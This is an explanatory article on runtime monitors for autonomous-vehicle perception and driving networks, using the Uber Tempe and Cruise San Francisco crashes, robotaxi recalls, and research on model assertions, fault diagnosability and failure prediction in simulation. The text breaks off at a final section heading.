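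Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history through reclassifications, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer delayed emergency braking. When the company replayed the crash data through the new version, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation included all these changes and six months of other development, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. The crash had so many causes that a better monitor alone might not have prevented it.

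### What a monitor could have used

A fault counter would have read zero before the crash. Uber's system was designed to sound an alert and immediately hand control back to the operator if it detected a fault, such as a sensor error or even a problem with data recording. The system repeatedly reclassified an object ahead of the car but did not treat this as a fault, so the reclassifications did not trigger an alert that could have brought the operator's eyes back to the road.

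A monitor of the model's confidence might have done better, because frequent switching between two classes may mean that their scores were close, but the NTSB did not publish the scores. A monitor of image quality would have been of limited use. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's video only about two seconds before impact, but the road was dark for the whole trip, so a darkness alarm would not have singled out the seconds before the crash.

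The class changes are more specific. In the lidar record, the object's class first changed 4.2 seconds before impact, then several more times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. A rule that raises an alarm when the same object changes class three times within two seconds would have triggered during that interval, early enough for automatic braking within Uber's own limits.

An alert based on class changes would probably have come too late for the operator. Earlier on the same trip, she had needed three seconds to take control after an alert. The NTSB estimated that a driver had to brake at full force about two seconds before impact to stop in time. She would therefore have needed the alert about five seconds before impact, when the lidar record did not yet contain a class change.

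The rule also benefits from hindsight. The NTSB's table covers only the approach to the crash, but Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. If the classification of distant objects often changes at night, the rule would brake for many of them and recreate the false-alarm problem that led Uber to delay braking. The monitor would also have to link detections by position. If it relied on software that treats each reclassified object as a new one, it would receive several short-lived objects, each with only one class.

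### Writing expectations as code

*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) cites the Tempe crash as one reason to check models for such inconsistencies. Programmers have long used assertions, which are statements that must be true if the program is working, such as "this list is not empty". A model assertion applies the same idea to a model's inputs and outputs. It is a small function that returns a severity score, where 0 means no violation was found. Software can then log or count silent errors that violate the assertion, or use them to trigger a fallback.

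One of their examples compares two detectors, one using lidar and the other a camera:

1. Project each box found by the lidar detector onto the camera image.
2. Check whether any box found by the camera detector overlaps it.
3. Return the number of lidar boxes that have no overlapping camera box.

If the lidar detector finds three cars and the camera detector finds only two of them, the score is 1. The rule doesn't count cars that the camera finds and the lidar misses, so a designer who wants to count those too needs a second loop.

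To check consistency over time, the developer specifies how to identify an object, which of its attributes should stay the same and a minimum duration *T*. The software then generates checks that flag the output if an attribute changes, or if an object appears, vanishes and reappears within *T* seconds. One example is a model that classifies heart rhythms. Cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation, so the check flags the output if the model switches from one rhythm to another and back within 30 seconds.

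Kang and colleagues tested six assertions on television news, street video, driving data and heart recordings. They drew 50 alarms at random for each assertion and checked by hand whether the model had made an error.

| Assertion | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|
| Same face keeps its identity, gender and hair colour within a scene | 100% |
| Heart rhythm does not switch back within 30 seconds | 100% |
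| Three vehicle boxes do not overlap heavily | 100% |
| Lidar and camera detectors agree | 98% |
| Vehicle does not vanish and reappear | 96% |
| Vehicle does not appear only briefly | 88% |

Each assertion needed at most 60 lines of code. In the street video, the assertions also caught errors that a monitor relying on low confidence would have missed, because the detector had made them with high confidence, some around the 94th percentile of all its boxes.

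These precision figures are high, and for the two detectors the reason is simple. If one reports a vehicle where the other reports none, at least one of them must be wrong. The detectors also made many errors. On the driving data, the camera detector initially scored 10.6 out of 100 on mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a model finds and locates objects. With a better detector, errors would be rarer and the precision of the alarms lower. A sample of alarms also cannot be used to count the errors the assertions missed.

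The checks also need frequent data. The driving data had only two frames a second, which Kang and colleagues considered too few for the flicker test. At that rate, the Tempe sequence from first detection to impact would fill about 11 frames.

Engineers can also use the alarms after a drive to improve the detector. The researchers chose images to label partly based on violated assertions, and reached a target accuracy on the street video with 40% fewer labels than with random selection. They also had the software correct some errors automatically, for example by filling in a vehicle that vanished for one frame. Training the detector on these corrections raised its mean average precision on the street video from 34.4 to 49.9 without any new human labels.

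### Working out which module is wrong

When the lidar and camera detectors disagree, the car still has to determine which is correct. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a theory that computer engineers developed for groups of processors that test one another. The theory shows how many faulty units can be identified from the test results.

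Suppose a car has separate detectors for its camera, lidar and radar, and compares the outputs of each pair. A comparison passes if both detectors report a pedestrian or neither does. The last column gives the smallest set of faults that would explain the results.

| Detectors that miss the pedestrian | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Simplest diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
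| None | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail | Lidar faulty |
| Camera and radar | Fail | Pass | Fail | Lidar faulty |
| All three | Pass | Pass | Pass | No fault |

If at most one detector can be wrong at a time, the comparisons show which one is wrong. If the camera and radar both miss the pedestrian, the results are the same as for a faulty lidar, so the diagnosis is a lidar fault, even though the lidar is the only detector that is right. If all three miss the pedestrian, no comparison fails.

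The theory generalises this limit. It assumes that a sound unit always judges the units it tests correctly, while a faulty unit may return any verdict. The results are then guaranteed to identify up to *t* faulty units among *n* if and only if three conditions hold:

- *n* is at least 2*t* + 1.
- At least *t* other units test each unit.
- For every whole number *p* from 0 to *t* − 1, any group of *n* − 2*t* + *p* units tests more than *p* units outside the group.

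Antonante and colleagues illustrate the conditions with five processors in a ring, each testing the next. Five processors are enough to identify two faults under the first condition, but each has only one tester, so the second condition limits the guarantee to one fault. Suppose that processor 5 rejects processor 1, processor 2 rejects processor 3, and the other tests pass. The faulty processors could be 1 and 3, or they could be 1 and 2, with 2 wrongly rejecting 3. If each processor tested the next two, all three conditions would hold for two faults. Extra comparisons can therefore improve a diagnosis without extra sensors, up to the limit set by the number of processors.

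This theory fits perception modules imperfectly, because they produce different kinds of output at different rates and even fault-free modules sometimes disagree. In Tempe, the lidar detected the woman about three seconds before she became visible in the camera's video. A strict comparison of the two outputs might have raised an early alarm, but it would also have raised alarms for many harmless objects beyond the range of the headlights.

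*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) therefore allows for unreliable tests. In its main probabilistic model, each possible failure has a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*. Each failure that a test covers contributes a factor of 1 − *d* if it is present and 1 − *f* if it is absent, and the probability that the test passes is the product of these factors. For example, if a test compares a camera detector with a lidar detector, and *d* = 90% and *f* = 2% for each, it raises an alarm 4% of the time when both detectors are right, 90% of the time when one is wrong and 99% of the time when both are wrong.

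That last figure is plausible if the two detectors make different mistakes. If both miss the same pedestrian, their outputs agree and the test will usually pass, so the formula most overstates the chance of detection in the most dangerous case. Antonante and colleagues recognise the problem, and one of their non-probabilistic models allows a test to pass when everything it covers has failed. They also learn the rates from data, which can correct the average but not the formula's assumption that two failures are easier to detect than one.

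They compared three ways to combine the test results: searching for the smallest set of faults that explains them, calculating the most probable set, and training a neural network to predict the faults. The neural network is a monitor model whose inputs are test results. They recreated several realistic failures in a driving simulator running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Some of their methods identified faults more accurately than common baselines and gave enough warning to stop the simulated car before an accident. The calculation typically took less than five milliseconds. The results improved slightly when they included tests that compare successive moments, such as checking whether an obstacle has disappeared without leaving the field of view.

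### Consistent errors

All these checks detect an error only if it causes a contradiction. If Uber's software had classified the woman as a bicycle throughout, the count of class changes would have been zero. A comparison between detectors would also have found no disagreement if each had classified her as a bicycle. Detectors can easily share this error if engineers train them on similar data, such as images in which nearly everyone with a bicycle is riding it. Using different sensors protects against glare or a dirty lens, but much less against a gap that the training sets share.

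Smoothing can also hide the evidence. Many tracking programs take a majority vote over an object's recent classes to give the planner a stable answer. In a case like Tempe, such a vote could replace a changing wrong class with a steady wrong one. A monitor that reads the smoothed output would then have no class changes to count, so it needs the raw classifications.

A check based on movement would be harder to pass. A person who walks across a lane for half a second covers about 70 centimetres, which contradicts both a prediction that she will stand still and one that she will follow the lane. A monitor could measure these prediction errors whatever class the software had assigned to her. But if every detector missed her, there would be no predicted path to compare with her movement.

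### Hazards without a fault in the standards

ISO 21448, the standard on functional insufficiencies, fits the Tempe crash better than a standard for broken parts. Under ISO 21448, the software's inability to anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk was an insufficiency, and a person crossing there was the condition that triggered it. Developers following the standard should reduce known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Jaywalking was a known scenario, since Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. The developers could have changed the software or restricted where the car drove without waiting for a runtime monitor to discover the problem.

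The first edition of ISO 21448 appeared in 2019, after the crash, and Antonante and colleagues criticised it for offering only high-level considerations on perception. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, addresses machine-learning components directly. It covers hazards from insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so a missed pedestrian falls within its scope whether the cause is a gap in the training data or a defective chip.

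In 2026, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled the software in 105 driverless vehicles over a similar gap. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations, particularly at active emergency scenes. The defect description names no broken component. As The Next Web reported in *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*, an empty vehicle had entered a fire scene in Las Vegas on 20 June, where no cones blocked the road. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and nobody was hurt.

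Quartz (2026) quotes Zoox as saying its update adds the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. Smoke obscures cameras and scatters a lidar's light but has little effect on radar, so comparing the sensors' outputs might have produced a warning. Counting earlier incidents would not have produced one, since Zoox said this was the only event of its kind.

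## The 2023 Cruise crash, in which a wheel diagnostic stopped the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the pedestrian signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph (35 km/h) and threw her into the next lane. A driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was travelling in that lane. It hit her, stopped for a moment and then pulled forward, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. The Uber car in Tempe had reported no fault, but the Cruise car raised an alarm about one of its wheels, which ended the dragging, although its software never recognised that a person was under the car.

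Cruise (2024) published the findings of two firms it had hired. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's recorded data. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two accounts into one timeline. He recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. Parts of Exponent's analysis are heavily redacted.

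### From the impact to the second stop

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman lands in the car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her, and the anti-lock brakes activate |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
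| 3.8 | A wheel spins, and traction control activates |
| 5.8 | A wheel diagnostic puts the car into a degraded state |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

After a collision, Cruise's software inferred which side of the car had been hit from the tracks of nearby objects just before the impact. Its track of the woman had become intermittent after the Nissan hit her. Just before the impact, the lidars detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the adjacent lane, so the software placed her beside the car. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact of this kind, but its response to a side impact was to pull over in the outermost lane.

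The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped. But the map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position and drove the car on to find another. Exponent named the side-impact error as the root cause of this second movement and the map error as a contributing factor.

The software treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, so its failure to classify the woman consistently did not affect the response. It had no similar rule for the location of an impact. If it had treated the impact as frontal unless the sensors clearly showed otherwise, the car would have made an emergency stop.

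### What the diagnostic detected

When a car drives straight, its four wheels turn at nearly the same rate. The Cruise car's software used wheel sensors to add up the difference in rotation between the left rear wheel and the others. By 5.8 seconds, the total was large enough to trigger an alarm. A side camera had shown the woman's leg around that wheel more than two seconds earlier. Like a fault counter, this running total barely changes when a wheel slips briefly on a wet manhole cover, but it takes time to react. The alarm came two seconds after the traction-control event.

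The alarm put the car into what Cruise called a degraded state, meaning it had one or more "latched failures", which are malfunctions that stay on record until something clears them. Like AUTOSAR's supervision statuses, Cruise's five levels summarized many diagnostics, but Cruise also assigned each level a fallback.

| Level | Malfunction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless, but needs service | Keep working until the end of the shift |
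| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and return for repair |
| 3 | Reduced performance that puts safe driving at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually and steer to a safe place, clear of intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

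Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop. Koopman disputes this and quotes the wording of level 4, a gradual stop, as a better fit to the timeline. The car's speed and stopping time support him. The car never exceeded 7.7 mph (3.4 metres a second) while dragging the woman, and it took three seconds to stop, so its average deceleration was at most about 1.2 metres per second squared. If it had braked as hard as it did on average after the first impact, it would have stopped within a second.

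The software classified the reading as a vehicle malfunction, but Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car's diagnostics had been working that day. In the morning they had flagged the right front camera for recalibration, and technicians had cleaned the sensors and confirmed the calibration. An engineer who tested the wheel diagnostic only against mechanical faults would count its alarm as false, even though the alarm was useful because it stopped the car.

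How much harm the wheel diagnostic prevented is uncertain. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said the next day that the car would otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet (30 metres) or one full block while looking for a place to pull over. The car might have found a place sooner.

A side camera provided better evidence than the wheel sensors, but the perception software made less use of it. The woman's feet and lower legs were in the camera's view from the collision until the car came to rest. The software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Koopman compares this to forgetting that a pedestrian was nearby, and he cites the crash as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies as well as broken parts.

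### When the wrong diagnosis is good enough

The wheel alarm helped because stopping was a reasonable response to almost anything that could have caused it, so the software did not have to identify the cause. A wheel that turns at a different speed from the others may have a seized brake, a failed sensor, ice under it or an obstruction against it. A car moving at the speed of a slow cyclist on a city street should stop if a brake has seized or a wheel is obstructed. If the sensor has failed, stopping reduces the car's availability and probably does little other harm.

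The choice of fallback mattered as much as the alarm, though. If Cruise's engineers had assigned the wheel reading to level 3, the prescribed response would have been to pull over. The car was already doing that, and it was injuring the woman, so the same alarm at the same moment would not have helped her.

The argument is weaker on a motorway, where stopping in the lane may be more dangerous than a failed wheel sensor. Designers therefore have to compare the danger of each fallback with that of every likely cause of the alarm, in every kind of place the vehicle drives.

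The missing diagnosis also matters after the car has stopped, because a recovery crew that believes the car has a wheel fault may reasonably move it out of traffic. In San Francisco, emergency responders could see the woman under the car, so they repeatedly told Cruise's remote staff not to move it.

Responding to an earlier signal might have prevented the dragging. The anti-lock brakes activated 0.23 seconds after the impact, while the car was still slowing down for its first stop. A rule that kept the car stationary whenever a wheel anomaly accompanied a detected collision would have applied before the car began to pull over. The rule would raise many false alarms, because hard braking can activate anti-lock brakes without anyone being under a wheel, but each would come after a collision and would only make the car wait for a person to check. The rule is easy to propose in hindsight, and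 judging how well it would work would require records of other collisions.

### The minimal risk condition

A *minimal risk condition* is the state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. The term comes from J3016, a set of definitions for driving automation published by the engineering association SAE International. Koopman points out that J3016 requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It does not require the lowest achievable risk, and it explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

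Koopman objects that the name "minimal risk condition" implies more than its definition provides. Cruise had designed the pullover so that a car could reach a minimal risk condition away from moving traffic. The car's final position may well have been safer for other drivers, but moving there endangered the woman. Koopman therefore wants the software to locate every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the vehicle, before the vehicle moves at all.

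Koopman also argues that the car should have waited for help. It stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving again quickly.

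That criticism had some basis, because a stopped car can also be a hazard. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that a 2025 power outage in San Francisco left Waymo's robotaxis standing in the middle of streets, and that at least a hundred Baidu taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city in April 2026. Always stopping in place would have helped in the Cruise crash but caused trouble in those cases.

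A better way to choose a fallback is to consider what each option depends on. Stopping requires little more than working brakes, while pulling over also requires a correct map, a clear path and accurate perception of everyone nearby. After the collision, the Cruise software had just lost track of a pedestrian in front of the car, so a fallback should not have relied on its perception. For a car with a failing battery and sound sensors, pulling over would usually be the better choice.

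### The recall

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 (recall 23E-086). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, quotes the company's description of the defect. After some collisions, the collision-detection subsystem could make the car pull over when it should have remained stationary, for example if it had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise stated that, with the update, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. In its description, Cruise did not specify whether the new software located impacts more accurately or responded more cautiously to uncertain ones.

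According to the recall summary *NHTSA Recall #23E086000*, Cruise sent the update to its supervised test cars and was to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations.

NHTSA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a more cautious rule would have reduced availability. Cruise identified 2,759 reports relevant to the investigation, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian and five involved a collision with one. Keeping the car stationary after those five collisions would hardly have affected availability. A practical rule would apply more often, because it would also have to cover objects that the software could not classify and collisions that the software registered by mistake.

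### Water that the software recognised

Cruise's wheel diagnostic misread the cause but led to a suitable response. The opposite happened in San Antonio in 2026, when software from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, identified a hazard and the car drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted that May, describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road on 20 April. The car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek; nobody was hurt.

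Slowing down is a natural compromise when a detector is unsure. It suits a shallow puddle and gives the software more time to judge the depth. When the water is deep, slowing down helps only if the car then stops before reaching it. In this case, the software would have passed a test that checked only whether it had recognised the water.

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) calls this an interim remedy and lists the final one as still under development. The restrictions reduced the chance that a car would meet a flood, but they depended on the flood being predicted.

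A month later, an empty Waymo car got stuck during a storm in Atlanta. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a journalist's Waymo taxi getting stuck three times on one trip in the same storm. It first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it was trying to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later it entered a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that the software also sometimes failed to recognise the water.

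Waymo then paused its service in six cities. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that it paused service again in San Francisco in November, after several cars had caused traffic jams on flooded streets. Pausing a fleet is also a fallback, but it makes every car in the city unavailable.

School buses are too common for a company to keep its cars away from them. In December 2025, Waymo recalled software that could let a car pass a school bus with flashing red lights after slowing or stopping for it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the recall's software update worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo says it has received no citations for such incidents since March 2026.

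## Predicting failures of a driving network in simulation

Measuring a monitor's detection rate takes hundreds of failures, which nobody can safely collect on public roads. Researchers therefore use simulators. Many experiments use Udacity's simulator, in which a single neural network steers a car around a closed track. The network turns each front-camera image into a steering angle. It learns by *behavioural cloning*, in which a person drives the track, the simulator records each image with the person's steering angle, and training adjusts the network until it reproduces those angles.

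No single output of a driving network is clearly wrong, because a car can take a bend on many slightly different lines and the next steering command can correct a small error. The researchers therefore define a failure as the car leaving the road or hitting something. The monitor has to predict such a failure a few seconds ahead.

### SelfOracle

Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposed a monitor called SelfOracle, which several later researchers used as a yardstick. It assumes that a network trained in sunshine is likely to fail on images unlike those it has learned from. To recognise such images, it checks how well an auto-encoder can compress and rebuild them. Setting up and running the monitor takes five steps:

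1. Record images of normal driving and train the auto-encoder to rebuild them.
2. Calculate the reconstruction error *e* of each image. For an image with width *W*, height *H* and *C* colour channels, this is the mean squared difference between the original values *x* and the rebuilt values *x′*: *e* = (1/*WHC*) Σ(*x* − *x′*)².
3. Fit a gamma distribution to the errors. This is a family of skewed curves for positive quantities, with a shape α and a rate β: *f*(*e*) = β^α *e*^(α−1) exp(−β*e*) / Γ(α), where Γ is the gamma function.
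4. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε and set the threshold θ at the error that the fitted distribution exceeds with probability ε. If *F* is its cumulative distribution, θ = *F*⁻¹(1 − ε).
5. During the drive, average the last *k* errors and raise an alarm if the average exceeds θ.

The gamma curve is roughly justified because the mean of the squared pixel errors approximately follows a gamma distribution if the error in each pixel is normally distributed. For one set of images, the fitted shape parameter was 15, which puts the threshold at 1.46 times the mean error for a false alarm rate of 5%, 1.70 times for 1% and 1.99 times for 0.1%. Finding the 0.1% threshold by counting images would take a great many, since only about one normal image in 1,000 would exceed it. Fitting the curve takes fewer images, but the resulting threshold is accurate only if the curve also fits the rare large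 errors.

Averaging keeps a single odd frame from triggering an alarm. Suppose the threshold is 1.46 times the mean error and the monitor averages ten frames. One frame with three times the usual error raises the average by 20%, which is not enough for an alarm. If fog instead doubles the error in every frame, the average crosses the threshold after five frames, or about half a second at the simulator's 10 to 12 frames a second.

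### Detection and false alarms

Stocco and Calzana trained three published steering networks on sunny laps of three tracks, until each could drive several laps without failing. They ran 72 simulations of two laps each, nine of them in the same sunny conditions. In the others, darkness, rain, fog or snow built up and receded in 60-second cycles, and the cars often left the road. An alarm counted as a detection only if it fell within a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the failure. The table gives the results for a *variational* auto-encoder, which learns a probability distribution over its compressed codes. It had the highest detection rate of the auto-encoders at the 5% setting.

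| Chosen false alarm rate | Failures detected | False alarm rate in sunshine | False alarm rate in altered weather or light | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The false alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit in sunshine, but in altered conditions it was more than twice the 5% target and about five times the 1% target. Stocco and Calzana had expected an increase, because rain makes an image unusual even when the car stays on the road. The chosen rate therefore holds only for images like those used to fit the curve. The paper's introduction gives the 77% detection rate with a 1% false alarm rate, but its results show 77% only at the 5% setting.

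These rates are per three-second window, and an hour contains 1,200 windows. In sunshine, the 5% setting would produce about 55 false alarms an hour and the 1% setting two or three. If a car left the road once in 100 hours of sunny driving, the 1% setting would produce about 240 false alarms for every failure. Precision reached 28% in the experiment only because the cars failed much more often than that.

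The monitor's performance hardly fell when Stocco and Calzana required it to raise the alarm six seconds before the failure. They caution that this may be partly due to their tracks. The bad weather built up gradually, so the images were already unusual long before the car left the road. An early alarm may therefore have reflected the fog rather than an imminent failure, and a sudden hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, would give no such warning.

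An auto-encoder with only one hidden layer did nearly as well as the variational one, detecting 72% of failures at the 5% setting. A convolutional auto-encoder, a type designed for images, detected fewer than 4%. It may have reconstructed the foggy images too well, since the method works only if the auto-encoder reconstructs unfamiliar input poorly. DeepRoad, an older method that compares each new image with a stored sample of training images, detected 33% with a similar false alarm rate. A later monitor, DeepGuard, used the reconstruction error of variational auto-encoders to prevent collisions with the roadside.

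### Measuring the steering network's uncertainty

SelfOracle gives an image the same score whether the steering network is well or badly trained, because it does not use that network to compute the score. If a faulty network misreads sunny images, the auto-encoder's scores will still be normal, at least until the car drifts to an unusual position. Researchers therefore tried scores that depend on the steering network.

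ThirdEye, from 2022, computes a failure-prediction score from attention maps, which give each pixel a weight *h* for its influence on the steering angle. One version is the average weight, (1/*WH*) Σ*h*. Another applies an auto-encoder to the map instead of to the camera image. The version that worked best measures how much the map changes from one frame to the next. Computing a map for every image is slow.

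Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested two methods that obtain several steering angles for the same image and measure how far they disagree. With angles *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and their mean *ȳ*, the score is the variance:

*u* = (1/*n*) Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)².

The methods differ in how they obtain the angles. *Monte Carlo dropout* runs one network *n* times and switches off a random selection of its neurons each time. Many developers do this during training to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few neurons, but they normally leave all neurons on when the network is in use. A *deep ensemble* consists of *n* networks with the same design and training data but different random starting values, so each has somewhat different weights after training.

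Suppose five networks return steering angles of 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 degrees to the right. The mean is 3 and the variance is 0.4. If they return −9, −1, 3, 7 and 15 degrees, where negative values mean left, the mean is still 3 but the variance is 64. A car that followed the mean would steer the same way in both cases, although the networks agree only in the first.

Grewal and colleagues compared these methods with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on 265 recorded failures, all with the same type of steering network, NVIDIA's DAVE-2. Some failures happened in extreme or moderate weather, and others in sunshine with networks that researchers had deliberately trained badly. All the monitors used a threshold from a fitted gamma distribution. The detection rates and precision in the table are averages over warnings one, two and three seconds before the failure.

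| Monitor | Failures detected | Failures of faulty networks detected | Precision | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 93% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 92% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 95% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 95% | 24% | About 105 times an ensemble's |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 57% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

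The ensembles detected 6 percentage points more failures than ThirdEye and 15 more than SelfOracle. SelfOracle did worst on the faulty networks, as expected from its design, but detected 95% of failures in extreme weather. When the monitors had to predict failures three seconds ahead, the detection rate fell to 84% for both ensembles and 64% for SelfOracle.

In extreme weather, the ensemble of five had a precision of only 42%, compared with 100% for the ensemble of 50. The smaller ensemble needs few computing resources because DAVE-2 itself is small, at less than 5 megabytes. An ensemble of five multiplies the computation by five, which matters more for a large perception network that already uses most of a car's processor. SelfOracle's memory use of 27.6 gigabytes is probably due to the software used in the test rather than the method, because another team ran SelfOracle on a small rover.

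The comparison may also overstate how well all the monitors would perform in practice. Grewal and colleagues reported each one at the threshold that gave its best results on the test failures, but a designer has to choose a threshold before the failures happen. They also describe their false alarms as coming from sunny runs in one passage and from abnormal conditions in another, so their precision figures are hard to compare with SelfOracle's original ones.

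### Checking the network against a mirror image

Another way to test the steering network is to alter its input in a way that should have a predictable effect. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, turned the idea into a runtime monitor, MarMot. In one of its checks, the software mirrors the camera image and runs the steering network again. The second steering angle should be the opposite of the first. If the network returns *s* for the original image and *s′* for the mirrored one, the score is

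*u* = |−*s* − *s′*|.

If the network steers 5 degrees to the right on the original and 1 degree to the left on the mirror image, the score is 4. Four other checks darken the image, change its contrast, blur it or add noise. None of these changes should affect the steering much, so the score is the difference between the steering angles before and after the change, |*s* − *s′*|. Each check needs only one extra run of the network.

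A low score does not prove that the steering is correct. A network that always steered straight ahead would score 0 on all five checks but would leave the road at the first bend. The mirror check also assumes that left and right are interchangeable, so it would not suit a network that overtakes other cars, because traffic rules usually allow overtaking on one side only.

Ayerdi and colleagues could not set every monitor's threshold with SelfOracle's method, because some of the scores did not fit any standard distribution. Instead, they set the threshold 10% above the highest score from a set of normal laps. This rule is simple, but a single odd frame in those laps can raise the threshold for every later drive.

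They tested the monitors on ThirdEye's published simulator recordings, which Grewal and colleagues also used. The mirror check caught 54% of the failures in bad weather, and the contrast check caught 88% of the failures of faulty networks. SelfOracle caught 100% of the bad-weather failures and 79% of the faulty-network failures. An ensemble of ten networks caught 26% and 22%, although Grewal and colleagues later reported more than 90% for ensembles of the same type of network.

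The choice of threshold cannot fully explain this gap, because the ensemble also did poorly on the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a threshold. This area is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen normal drive, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For the faulty networks, the ensemble's area was 0.42. A more likely reason is how each team built its ensembles. Grewal and colleagues used only networks that drove reliably in sunshine. To judge a faulty network, Ayerdi and colleagues used ten networks with the same fault, such as the same share of wrong labels in their training data. Their version is closer to what would happen in practice, because engineers who don't know about a mistake in their training data would train the whole ensemble on it.

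### Forecasting a safety metric

All these scores measure whether an image is unusual or a network uncertain, which is only indirectly related to danger. An uncertain network may do no harm on a wide, empty road. More recent monitors are designed to predict the danger itself. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) describes a monitor that forecasts a *safety metric*, a number that measures how close the system is to breaking a safety requirement.

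Their main example is an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centreline of a runway and must stay within 5 metres of it. At each moment, the safety metric is

*y* = |distance from the centreline| − 5 metres,

so a value of 0 or more means that the aircraft has broken the requirement. The monitor forecasts the next *h* values of *y* from the recent values of *y*, the recent outputs *o* of the neural network and a description *x* of the conditions, such as the angle of the sun:

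forecast of *y* from *t* + 1 to *t* + *h* = *g*(*h*, recent *y*, recent *o*, *x*).

The forecast is a probability distribution, and the monitor bases its alarms on the unfavourable tail. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres from the centreline, so *y* is −2. The forecast for two seconds later has a median of −1, which is still safe, but gives a 5% chance of a value above 0.5. A cautious designer would have the monitor raise an alarm.

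Sharifi and colleagues tested four forecasting networks on the aircraft and on a lane-keeping car, using more than 7,500 hours of GPU time. A Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network designed to combine measurements over time with fixed facts about the situation, was the most accurate. It performed best when forecasting only as far ahead as the minimum time needed to react.

The method does not need the monitored model's training data or internal activations, which helps companies that buy the model from a supplier. But it needs the true distance from the centreline, which Sharifi and colleagues calculate from satellite positioning. If that measurement drifts, the forecast starts from a wrong value. A collision metric is harder to obtain because it requires the vehicle's true distance from objects that its perception software may have missed.

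### EvoEye's search for its own blind spots

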